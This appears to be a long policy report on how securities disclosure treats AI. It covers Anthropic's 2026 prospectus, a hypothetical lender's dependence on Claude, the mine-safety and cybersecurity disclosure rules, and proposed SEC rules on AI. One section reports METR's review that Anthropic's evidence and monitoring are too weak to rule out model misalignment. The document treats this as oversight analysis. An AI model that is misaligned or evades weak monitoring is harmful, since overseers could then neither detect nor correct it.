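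In a June analyst note, PitchBook (2026) warned that it would lower one of its scores for Anthropic if the S-1 lacked a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. Chip suppliers planned to buy about $26 billion of shares in the offering, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*. That was about 40% of the most Anthropic then expected to raise. A supplier that owns a large stake has a reason to keep supplying Anthropic, but Anthropic may find it more awkward to switch suppliers.

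Anthropic's figures on suppliers are so precise partly because its signed contracts include prices. It has no contract with Claude, so its accounts contain no similar total for the cost of replacing the model's work.

### What a lender using Claude could learn

Anthropic reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, including more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. A lender that pays $2 million a year to have Claude read pay slips and recommend loan decisions would be one of the larger customers, yet it would provide only about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic would have no reason to mention losing that customer, but if the lender could not process applications without Claude, losing access might force it to stop lending.

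This lender could learn much about its supplier's finances from the prospectus. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so it is unlikely to go bankrupt soon. A shortage of computing is a more plausible threat. Anthropic warns that a shortage may leave it unable to "adequately serve our customers". The lender could reasonably prepare by arranging a second model or keeping enough staff to handle urgent cases.

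The lender would also learn how long customer data is kept for one of the models, Fable, which matters to anyone handling borrowers' financial records. The prospectus also describes a dispute that began when Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using them. Anthropic warns that other customers may hesitate to buy or may demand extra protection in their contracts. A dispute like this means the lender might have to replace a model even if it works well.

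A company that uses Claude to read applicants' pay slips could not learn from the prospectus how often Claude misreads them, because that depends on the company's own documents and instructions. It would have to run Claude on a few thousand old applications and compare the results with incomes it has verified. Its contract, not the prospectus, would determine how much notice it gets before Anthropic retires a model.

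The prospectus may still put some pressure on this lender. Now that the developer has warned in a legal document that safeguards can fail, the lender's managers will find it harder to argue that they had no reason to test the model. Its shareholders gain less, because they can't learn from the 93 pages of risk factors that their company uses Claude. The lender would have to tell them.

### Frank by whose standard?

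Mills calls the prospectus an "unusually candid" warning about a technology that its developer may find increasingly hard to control. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes nearly the opposite view after reading it closely. He finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

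They are comparing the document with different things. It is franker than other prospectuses, since companies selling shares do not normally mention the end of humanity, but milder than Amodei's other statements. "Concerns have been raised" is a weak summary of the views of a chief executive who puts the probability as high as 25%. Investors could find his estimate elsewhere, so the omission probably misled few of them, but Mowshowitz is right that the company chose milder language for this audience.

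Securities law gives Anthropic little reason to describe its risks more strongly. A person with $1,000 in Anthropic shares loses the same amount whether the company goes bankrupt or its technology kills everyone. The company also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For shareholders, this is a warning about uninsured losses, but it also means that there might be no one able to compensate the people harmed.

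*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) bases its criticism on this difference. The prospectus presents job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power as risks to Anthropic. It even lists the company's public statements about AI risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, and the charity Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm.

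Chakravorti found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in customers' dependence on AI. If a lender's staff have forgotten how to assess applications, they can't take over when the AI fails. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". Among other things, it would name the people responsible for checking the AI's work and explain whether they have enough time, information and power to reject its decisions.

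One reply to Chakravorti is that a prospectus is for investors, and the criticism calls for a different kind of document. A lender's prospectus does not add up its borrowers' losses either. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research whom Ortutay quotes, praises the rules for making companies set out the risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest.

That reply works for most companies but less well for Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people, and Chakravorti complains that the company has so far described its efforts rather than the results. His proposal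 would fit well in that report. He also argues that harm to outsiders could eventually cost shareholders money, but this adds little, because companies must already disclose such costs if they are material.

### METR's review

Six days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had claimed in the report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined the evidence for that claim, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

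METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing the withheld examples, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

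The reason for the low risk matters as much as the conclusion. Suppose two banks have never been robbed, one because its vault is strong and the other because it holds almost no cash. Only the first will stay safe as deposits grow. By METR's assessment, Anthropic was closer to the second bank. Two weeks later, Anthropic warned investors that AI might soon be dramatically accelerating its progress. Together, the two documents gave investors more reason for concern than either did alone, because the explanation METR found most convincing for the low risk may not last.

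| | Anthropic's prospectus | METR's review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | What could hurt an investment in Anthropic? | Does the evidence support Anthropic's claim of low risk? |
| Who weighs the evidence | Anthropic, with its lawyers and banks | An outside group |
| Strongest information | Audited accounts, contracts, customers and internal forecasts | A judgement of monitoring and tests, informed by withheld examples |
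| Main weakness | Anthropic can warn that safeguards may fail without showing how well they work | Readers cannot check the withheld examples themselves |
| What compels it | Securities law | No securities rule |

METR could not have told investors about the SpaceX contract or the cost of short-term computing, because its review did not cover them. But a prospectus rarely includes an outsider's opinion that the company's evidence is inadequate. Accountants audit the annual financial statements in a prospectus, but no one is required to audit its statements about AI safety. Anthropic could probably also have lawfully omitted the withheld examples, because a court might well find them immaterial if even a critical reviewer thought the overall risk was low.

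### The delay in November

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one.

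The prospectus probably did not cause the slowdown. Amodei had already called for slower progress in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and some of the staff moves were under way before the November announcement. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but five weeks later the company briefly slowed down alone.

Anthropic faced other pressures that were at least as strong. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

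Shareholders could not have forced the decision. One share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. A shareholder alarmed by the risk factors can sell but has almost no chance of replacing the managers. The same structure would protect them if shareholders wanted the company to move faster.

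The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, but it is weak evidence that they reward safety. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have been reacting to them. The delay was also small, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

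Drafting the prospectus may have prompted an internal check that outsiders cannot see. To warn that the company might soon reach its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, someone had to compare internal forecasts with the wording of the safety policy, and lawyers had to be satisfied with the answer. This is useful for a company about to train a more powerful model, but Anthropic presumably had to make the same comparison to follow its own policy. If so, the prospectus only made the result public.

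## Mine safety and cyberattacks: two earlier uses of investor disclosure

Since 2010, mine owners have had to report safety violations and deaths in their SEC filings. Since 2023, public companies have had to report serious cyberattacks. Both rules have been in force long enough to give some evidence of whether managers run an operation more safely when investors can read about its failures.

### Section 1503 and the mines

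In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, was a listed company. That July, Congress included a short provision on mine safety, Section 1503, in the Dodd-Frank Act, which mostly concerns banks and financial markets.

Under Section 1503, a company that reports to the SEC and operates a mine in the United States must include its safety record in every annual and quarterly report. For each mine, it must list the serious violations that federal inspectors found, the orders they issued, the fines they proposed, any deaths and any pending legal actions. It must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which inspectors use to remove miners from a dangerous area immediately. The SEC adopted its own version of these requirements in December 2011, according to ISHN's *Wall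 Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records* (2011).

The federal mine inspectorate already published most of this information online, so Section 1503 mainly put existing records into documents that investors read. Researchers can therefore study the effect of disclosing a record to investors separately from the effect of making it public.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not, before and after the change. The second group shows roughly what would have happened without the change. Suppose annual injuries fell from 100 to 80 at the exempt mines and from 100 to 70 at the covered mines. Only the difference between 80 and 70, a reduction of 12.5%, would count as an effect of disclosure.

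Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that at the mines of 151 SEC-registered owners, injuries fell by 13% relative to the other mines, and citations for safety violations fell by about 11% per hour of inspection. Counting citations per hour matters because inspectors who spend longer in a mine usually find more violations.

Covered mines also produced less per hour of work, though Christensen and colleagues called the evidence for this only "suggestive" in an earlier version of the study. This lower productivity is a drawback of the rule, but it also makes the safety gains more believable. If owners had merely become better at contesting citations or had stopped reporting minor injuries, they would have had no reason to mine more slowly.

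The researchers think the most likely explanation is that investors became more aware of safety problems. Another early version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost an average of 0.39% of its value when it disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K. For a company worth $2 billion, that is $7.8 million, far more than the fine for a typical violation. A manager who treated fines as a minor expense would have a much stronger reason to fix a dangerous mine roof.

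The Upper Big Branch disaster is the most obvious rival explanation, because it happened just before the law changed. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a working paper on earlier disasters, found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%. Christensen and colleagues attribute the same two changes to disclosure.

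A disaster frightens private owners too, so comparing listed companies with private ones should remove much of its effect. Some would remain if listed companies reacted more strongly, for example because journalists and politicians were watching them after Massey's failure. The working paper does not test Section 1503, so it weakens the case for disclosure without refuting it. The mining study is still the best evidence that disclosing a hazard in financial reports can change what happens on site.

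### The cybersecurity rule

The SEC adopted its cybersecurity rule in July 2023, and most companies had to start reporting attacks that December. The rule's two main parts cover individual attacks and a company's general preparations.

A company that decides a cyberattack is material must describe it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days. The deadline runs from that decision, not from the attack or its discovery, but the company must decide "without unreasonable delay", as Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains. It can wait longer if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T learned on April 19, 2024, that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. It told investors 12 weeks later, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay.

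Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe each year how it identifies and manages material cybersecurity risks, how its board oversees them, which managers are responsible for them, and what expertise those managers have. The item does not set a minimum standard of security, so a company with poor defenses can comply by describing them accurately.

The SEC's final cybersecurity rules require less than it had proposed. According to Kroll's *Tackling the 2023 SEC Cybersecurity Rules*, companies don't have to add up immaterial incidents to see whether they are material together, as the proposal would have required, though a series of related intrusions can still count as one incident. The SEC also dropped a proposal to make companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise.

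### How companies reported attacks

Many companies initially used Item 1.05 for attacks whose importance was still unclear. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) found that only one of the early filers had described the disruption to its operations as material. In May 2024, a senior SEC official asked companies to reserve Item 1.05 for attacks they had judged material and to report others under Item 8.01, the voluntary heading.

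Companies quickly followed this advice. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counts 17 companies that used Item 1.05 before the official's statement and nine that used it between then and the end of 2024. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, counts 28 companies that used Item 8.01 during roughly the second period.

Later counts differ. ComplianceHub (2026) reports that Debevoise had found 29 companies using Item 1.05 by May 2026 and 50 using Item 8.01, with five using both. But the edgar.tools database *Cybersecurity Disclosures* listed 71 incidents at 48 companies under Item 1.05 alone by mid-June. Even 48 companies would be less than 1% of those that file annual reports. FGS Global, a communications firm quoted in Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared*, called the filings "a trickle, not the flood" that many had expected.

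Counting only Item 1.05 filings would miss most reported cyberattacks. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used the text of filings, not their headings, to identify 309 that reported cyberattacks, of which only 48 carried Item 1.05. The 309 include reports of attacks from before the rule, but even afterwards, companies reported about two thirds of attacks under other headings.

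In a doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, Bell (2026) found that companies became more likely to file an 8-K after a breach and so disclosed breaches much sooner after discovering them. Their first reports were shorter and less specific than before, but more likely to discuss materiality and to be followed by an update. This is a reasonable trade-off for investors, who can act on an early warning and wait for the details.

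Other evidence on how detailed the disclosures are is mixed. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that fewer than 10% of disclosures detailed an attack's material impact. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found more detail in recent reports. This does not necessarily contradict Bell, because the law firm compared recent reports with the first ones filed under the rule, while Bell compared reports from before and after the rule.

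Investors reacted modestly to these reports. At 44 companies that reported attacks up to September 2024, share prices fell by an average of 0.7% on the first day and 2.1% over five days, according to figures cited in the Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest*. At 16 of the companies, prices had risen by more than 0.5% after a week, according to Intelligize. Bell found that prices moved more after an 8-K than after other breach announcements, even when the breaches were similarly severe.

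### The yearly descriptions

Investors have shown much less interest in the yearly descriptions under Item 106. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied 3,440 of them from 2024, the first year. The average description had 739 words, or about a page and a half. A language model could summarize it in about 40% of its length, which the researchers take as a measure of redundancy.

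They also counted concrete details, such as names, dates, numbers and abbreviations, and found about one for every 20 words. Even that rate may overstate how informative the companies' descriptions are. For example, AT&T's description names its "Audit Committee" and "Chief Security Office", which probably count as details but would do little to help an investor judge how well the company can stop an attack.

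The descriptions added new material. In the ordinary risk factors, about 76% of sentences on cybersecurity described the danger and 1% described the board's oversight. In the new sections, 13% described the danger and 20% described the board's oversight. But companies did not shorten their old warnings, so investors now have roughly twice as much to read on the subject.

Companies with an earlier cyberattack or known weaknesses in their computer controls did not write longer, more specific or more redundant descriptions than other companies. The length of a company's description tended to be close to that of similar companies. Companies whose annual reports suggested greater litigation risk wrote less and gave fewer specifics, which fits the concern that the risk of lawsuits discourages companies from disclosing information about AI.

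To see whether investors cared, the researchers examined share prices and trading around the release of 1,204 of the annual reports. Longer or more specific descriptions did not produce a measurably larger reaction. Analysts did not ask noticeably more about cybersecurity on earnings calls either. The researchers also tested how often people downloaded the descriptions, but that test included only 11 cases in which a company later added a missing description, so it provides very little evidence.

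These results show that better descriptions did not move prices more than worse ones. The requirement could still have been useful, because an investor might learn from even a weak description that a company has no security chief and wait for a lower price. Companies also have an unusually good reason to be vague about their defenses, since hackers can read the filings. A lender would have less of an excuse for hiding that its model rejects too many good borrowers, because few criminals could profit from knowing it.

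### Whether companies became more secure

The economist Ilan Strauss and co-authors, who support similar disclosure for AI, write that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked", citing Greenberg Traurig's finding that companies' reports had become more detailed. That finding and Bell's evidence on speed support the claim that the rule improved disclosure, but they are not evidence that companies have become harder to hack.

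Nobody has yet shown an effect of that kind. Counting attacks before and after 2023 would not establish one, because attackers also changed their methods and companies began reporting attacks they might once have kept quiet. Researchers could compare covered and exempt mines because inspectors recorded violations at both, but no federal inspector regularly tests the defenses of every public and private company and publishes the results.

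The closest evidence comes from older state laws that require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that after these laws passed, companies were more likely to increase their spending on cybersecurity and to have a cybersecurity officer. The effect was weaker at companies that had already taken real steps to manage the risk, which is consistent with the laws mainly pushing companies that had done little. But having to notify customers puts a different kind of pressure on companies than having to disclose to investors, so the result may not carry over.

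*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (2022) found that after a breach, companies advertised more jobs in cybersecurity, but also more in public relations and law. When a breach attracted more news coverage and online searches, companies shifted their recruiting toward security staff. This suggests that wide public attention can push companies to fix a problem rather than manage its publicity. A short notice under Item 8.01 that nobody outside the industry reads might not have the same effect.

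The yearly descriptions could also improve security without moving share prices. Experts interviewed by Haapamäki and Sihvonen thought the main benefit was inside companies, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*. A company has to decide and write down who handles a serious attack before it can describe this to investors. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews with experts whose field benefits when companies take such rules seriously.

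### SolarWinds and the push for repeal

The SEC's best-known cybersecurity case, against SolarWinds, concerned events from before the rule. SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells network management software. Hackers working for Russia hid malicious code in its software updates and used it to break into the networks of US government agencies and large companies. The campaign became public in December 2020.

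In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had publicly praised the company's security while employees privately described serious weaknesses. In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claims over the company's risk factors and its first reports of the cyberattack. He also rejected the SEC's argument that a law on internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity in general. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website was false. The statement described good password and access controls that the company allegedly lacked.

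The SEC dropped the rest of the suit in November 2025. ComplianceHub still presents it as a precedent for aggressive enforcement, but that is hard to maintain now that the SEC has abandoned it. The SEC had more success with four companies whose systems the same hackers had entered. In October 2024, they paid a total of about $7 million to settle charges that they had played down the intrusions. Unisys, a technology company, paid $4 million of that, partly because it had described the risk of an attack as hypothetical when it knew that two had already happened.

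These cases punished misleading statements about security, much as the AI-washing cases did for statements about automation, but they did not require companies to improve their security. According to ComplianceHub, the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 report by the spring of 2026, though the site expected one soon. That expectation may be wrong, because Intelligize's *Cybersecurity Risk Disclosures Rise as SEC Enforcement Recalibrates* describes the agency's approach as increasingly selective.

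In May 2025, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind the rule, Item 1.05 (DLA Piper, *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*, 2025). They argued that public reports interfere with confidential reporting to the authorities and give criminals another way to extort companies. The second concern is real. In November 2023, before the deadline had taken effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack.

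The associations went further in April 2026, in response to Atkins's review of Regulation S-K. They asked the agency to repeal both Item 1.05 and Item 106, or else to narrow them and protect companies' forward-looking statements about cybersecurity, according to freewritings.law. They complained that Item 106 makes cybersecurity the only risk with its own detailed disclosure requirement. Mine safety also has one, although Congress imposed it and it applies to only one industry.

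The SEC is sympathetic to at least some of this. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that in May 2026 the agency proposed to subject fewer companies to its full disclosure requirements and to rescind its two-year-old climate rules. But the SEC's November proposal on pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), leaves Item 106 unchanged.

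### What a lender's AI failures lack

Two rules are too few to prove which features of a disclosure requirement make it work. Still, the evidence of an effect on safety is stronger for the mining rule, which differs from the cybersecurity rule in ways that probably matter. Mistakes by a lender's model differ from both mine safety problems and cyberattacks.

| | Mine safety | Cyberattacks | Wrong decisions by a lender's model |
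| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What can be counted | Citations, orders, injuries and deaths | Break-ins | Refusals and defaults, but not most wrong refusals |
| Outside record | Federal inspection data | Notices to customers and, sometimes, hackers' own claims | Public data on mortgage refusals, which does not identify mistakes |
| What starts the 8-K deadline | Receiving an inspector's order | The company's decision that the attack is material | Nothing specific to AI |
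| Investors' reaction | Average fall of 0.39% after an imminent danger order | Average fall of 2.1% over five days | Large if revenue suffers, probably small otherwise |

A mine owner knows when a miner has broken a leg, but a lender that turns down a good borrower usually never finds out, because it cannot watch someone repay a loan it did not make. The lender could test its model by approving, say, 1,000 applicants chosen at random from those the model would have refused. If the model predicts 250 defaults and only 150 occur, the model is overestimating the risk. The lender would then have a figure it could publish, but it would have had to make 150 loans that defaulted to get it.

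Gradual errors are even harder to report. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a month, and each month its model wrongly refuses 200 more people than the month before. Over a year, it wrongly refuses 15,600 more people than it would have at its original error rate. No single month looks like an accident, because the error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points a month. At $150 of forgone profit per loan, the lender loses only about $2.3 million.

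A rule that copied Item 1.05 would therefore catch a faulty update that doubled refusals overnight much more easily than a slow decline. The SEC chose not to make companies add up unrelated small incidents, and that choice would be particularly unhelpful here unless the new rule treated all errors from the same model as one series.

Records kept outside a company can partly make up for its reluctance to count. Anyone who checks the mine inspectorate's website can catch a mine owner who leaves a citation out of an annual report. Mortgage lenders have to report each application and its outcome to the federal government, which publishes much of the data. Researchers can use it to see that a lender has started refusing more people, but not whether a model made the decisions or whether they were wrong. Personal loans such as Upstart's have no comparable public record. Bank examiners may review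 a lender's models, but their findings are confidential.

This limits what the mining study can show about AI. Section 1503 gave investors a count that inspectors had already made. A similar rule for lending would first need someone to count the model's mistakes. If the lender did the counting, its managers would choose how hard to look, and the lender that looked hardest might appear to have the worst model.

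The trigger matters for a similar reason. An imminent danger order starts the deadline whether or not the mine owner thinks the danger is important. Under Item 1.05, the company decides for itself whether an attack is material, and many have reported attacks without ever calling them material. A lender would have even more room for judgement, because it would have to decide both whether its model had failed and whether the failure mattered to investors. Some events would require less judgement, such as switching a model off or going back to an earlier version. But a deadline tied to switching off a model would give managers a reason to leave a faulty one running.

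Investors might not react even to a prompt and accurate report. Upstart's shares fell because its model's overly cautious assessments had reduced revenue, but wrongly refusing hardship relief costs a mortgage servicer so little that its share price would probably not move unless a regulator or newspaper took up the story. Mine inspectors can close part of a mine, so a danger to workers quickly threatens profits, but no inspector has similar power to protect borrowers who are refused relief.

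## Proposals for an AI disclosure rule

No SEC rule specifically requires companies to disclose information about AI. In late 2025, two groups each proposed one. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted companies to describe how they use AI and how it affects their operations and customers. Four researchers at the Social Science Research Council wanted companies to report serious AI failures within days and to describe each year which outside AI they depend on. By December 2026, the SEC had adopted neither proposal and was trying to cut other disclosure requirements.

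### The advisory committee's recommendation

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee makes recommendations that the agency does not have to follow. It adopted its recommendation on AI on December 4, 2025, by 14 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The committee had found companies' disclosures about AI "uneven and inconsistent". According to one source it cited, 60% of S&P 500 companies saw AI as a material risk, but only 15% disclosed anything about their boards' oversight of AI, as Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports.

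Under the recommendation, a company would define what it means by "artificial intelligence" and disclose how its board oversees AI, if it does. It would also report separately on its internal operations and on consumers, describing how it uses AI in each area and any material effects. Internal effects include layoffs, retraining and cybersecurity risks. On the consumer side, an airline might explain how AI influences its ticket prices.

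The committee wanted to fit these disclosures into existing items of Regulation S-K and give companies up to a year to prepare. It suggested Items 101, 103, 106 and 303, but not Item 105, which covers risk factors. Leaving out Item 105 seems sensible, because companies already publish many warnings about AI but disclose much less about how they use it.

*SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (Ervine, 2025) quotes the committee's draft, which would have companies report "how they are deploying AI and, if material, the effects". Read literally, the draft would require a company to describe its use of AI even if the effects were immaterial. Crowell & Moring reads the materiality condition as covering both the use and the effects. For a mortgage servicer whose model screens hardship requests, which reading applies could determine whether investors learn that the model exists.

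### Incident reports and an annual section

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI disclosure rule with the same structure as the cybersecurity rule. The SEC would start by issuing guidance, which does not bind companies but strongly influences what they file. The guidance would give examples of AI incidents that may be material, such as a systematic model failure, a major outage, or the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

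Companies would report material incidents within four business days under a new item on Form 8-K. Replacing a model would not trigger a report, but "a model failure that misprices loans" could. The researchers want a separate item partly because companies mostly use 8-Ks to announce good news. The researchers had a language model classify the AI-related 8-Ks they had collected, and it rated about two thirds as positive.

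The proposal defines the trigger as a meaningful effect on "operations, customers, compliance, or financial results", but it also makes materiality the governing standard. These standards can conflict. A lender would have to report thousands of wrong refusals that barely affect its profit if harm to customers is enough by itself, but could often omit them if the harm must matter to investors. The proposal does not resolve this conflict, which is its most important question for people harmed by a model.

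The annual report would include a standing section on AI, in which a company would explain where it uses AI, who is accountable for it, and how it tests and monitors its systems, introduces changes, and responds when something goes wrong. The company would also describe its key dependencies, including outside model providers, critical data sources, and reliance on a single cloud vendor. Of the proposed requirements, this one addresses AI dependence most directly.

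The researchers also propose that companies attach machine-readable labels to the main facts, so that analysts could compare hundreds of filings without reading each one. The SEC could use the labels too. It set up an AI task force in August 2025 to build tools that support work such as risk assessments, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026).

### How companies stay private

These filing requirements would apply only to companies that have a duty to file reports. The Exchange Act imposes that duty on a company with more than $10 million in assets once enough people hold its shares, even if it never lists them. Until 2012 the threshold was 500 "holders of record", meaning the owners named in the company's own register. The JOBS Act raised it that year to 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors (institutions and people with high incomes or substantial wealth).

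Congress also stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. A special purpose vehicle, which pools money from many investors to buy one company's shares, normally counts as a single holder. Strauss and colleagues would count each vehicle's investors instead. In this invented example, 1,100 people hold shares directly, including 200 who are not accredited, and everyone investing through a vehicle is accredited.

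| Invented company | Before 2012 | Since 2012 | Counting investors behind vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct investors | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Three vehicles with 400 investors each | 3 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 employees paid in shares | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Holders counted | 6,103 | 1,103 | 2,300 |
| Limit | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Must the company file reports? | Yes | No | Yes |

SEC rules already count the investors in a vehicle individually if the company knows that the vehicle's main purpose is to evade the limit. But a vehicle's organizers can usually point to another purpose, such as letting people invest smaller sums.

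The researchers would also narrow the employee exclusion and cap private fundraising, perhaps at $1 billion over a company's lifetime or at 250 shareholders. Only Congress can change the 2,000-holder limit or the employee exclusion. The SEC could start counting the investors behind investment vehicles without Congress, because the statute lets it define "held of record". Its current leaders are unlikely to want to, and private fundraising has grown. Companies and funds raised nearly $2.4 trillion under the main exemptions in 2025, compared with $588 billion in 2009.

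In October 2025, Strauss and colleagues argued that disclosure rules could not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI until Congress reversed the 2012 changes. Anthropic went public a year later with those changes still in force. It must now file periodic reports regardless of how many shareholders it has, so any new AI section in Form 10-K would apply to it. Its first annual report is due in early 2027.

So the private-company rules need not be reformed first, at least for Anthropic. But Anthropic chose when to list, and until then investors had no right to most of the information in its prospectus. OpenAI can still choose when to list. The same rules also limit what private lenders and insurers that use AI must disclose, and these firms get far less attention than AI developers.

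### The SEC's position

SEC chair Paul Atkins argued in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025), delivered on the day the committee voted, that investors could rely on "our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies. Such rules set a general standard, usually materiality, and leave each company to work out what it must disclose. Atkins urged the SEC not to write a detailed requirement for every "new thing" that affects a business.

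Strauss and colleagues also want materiality to decide what companies disclose, and they cite Atkins in support. They disagree with him about whether companies already apply the standard properly. They think companies treat too few facts as material, and that examples from the SEC would help.

Atkins can point out that Anthropic wrote long risk factors without an AI rule, but Onity and Rocket disclosed much less under the same principles. He could fairly answer the complaint that materiality leaves out harm to borrowers by saying that the SEC exists to protect investors and that other agencies should protect borrowers.

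Crowell & Moring thought the SEC was unlikely to act on the recommendation, and a year later the SEC had not acted. The closest thing to action has come from enforcement director David Woodcock, who is interested in companies that fail to disclose their use of AI and can pursue them without a new rule.

### What the SEC proposed in 2026

In a February speech, Atkins argued that companies could focus on risks more distinctive to their business if they didn't have to list "nearly every conceivable contingency," according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). That would make AI warnings shorter and more specific. The SEC had a similar aim in 2020 when it added Item 105's rules on generic and lengthy risk factors, but most companies continued to write extensive risk factors, as Corporate Compliance Insights notes.

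Atkins's suggested safe harbor might work better, because it addresses the fear of lawsuits that makes companies write so much. But it would protect companies that leave out the effects of "publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies". Suppose a widely used AI model failed for a week and newspapers covered it. A bakery chain might lose its chatbot, while a lender might have to stop lending. If the safe harbor covered both, the lender could leave out the clearest evidence of its dependence on AI. In February, Foley & Lardner described the idea as still conceptual, with no formal rulemaking.

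The formal proposals mostly concern other subjects. On November 13, the SEC proposed to rewrite its rules on executive pay. Most companies would report the pay of two executives, down from five or more, and would have more freedom to decide which details are material. Morrison Foerster expects SEC comments and liability risk to shift from formatting toward material omissions. A principles-based approach to AI similarly gives companies fewer instructions but more responsibility for what they leave out. Item 105 is not among the items the SEC lists for amendment in the pay proposal.

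Two proposals from May 2026 could affect AI disclosure more. One would let more than 80% of public companies disclose less because of their size. The smallest companies are already allowed to leave risk factors out of their annual reports. If the final rule extended that exemption to the larger group, many AI warnings could disappear, including useful ones.

The other proposal, still pending, would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Suppose a lender replaces its approval model in February and the change materially increases the lender's risk. Under the current rules, investors would read about it in the quarterly report in May, but under half-yearly reporting they might wait until August. Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reports end, companies should have to report more events as they happen.

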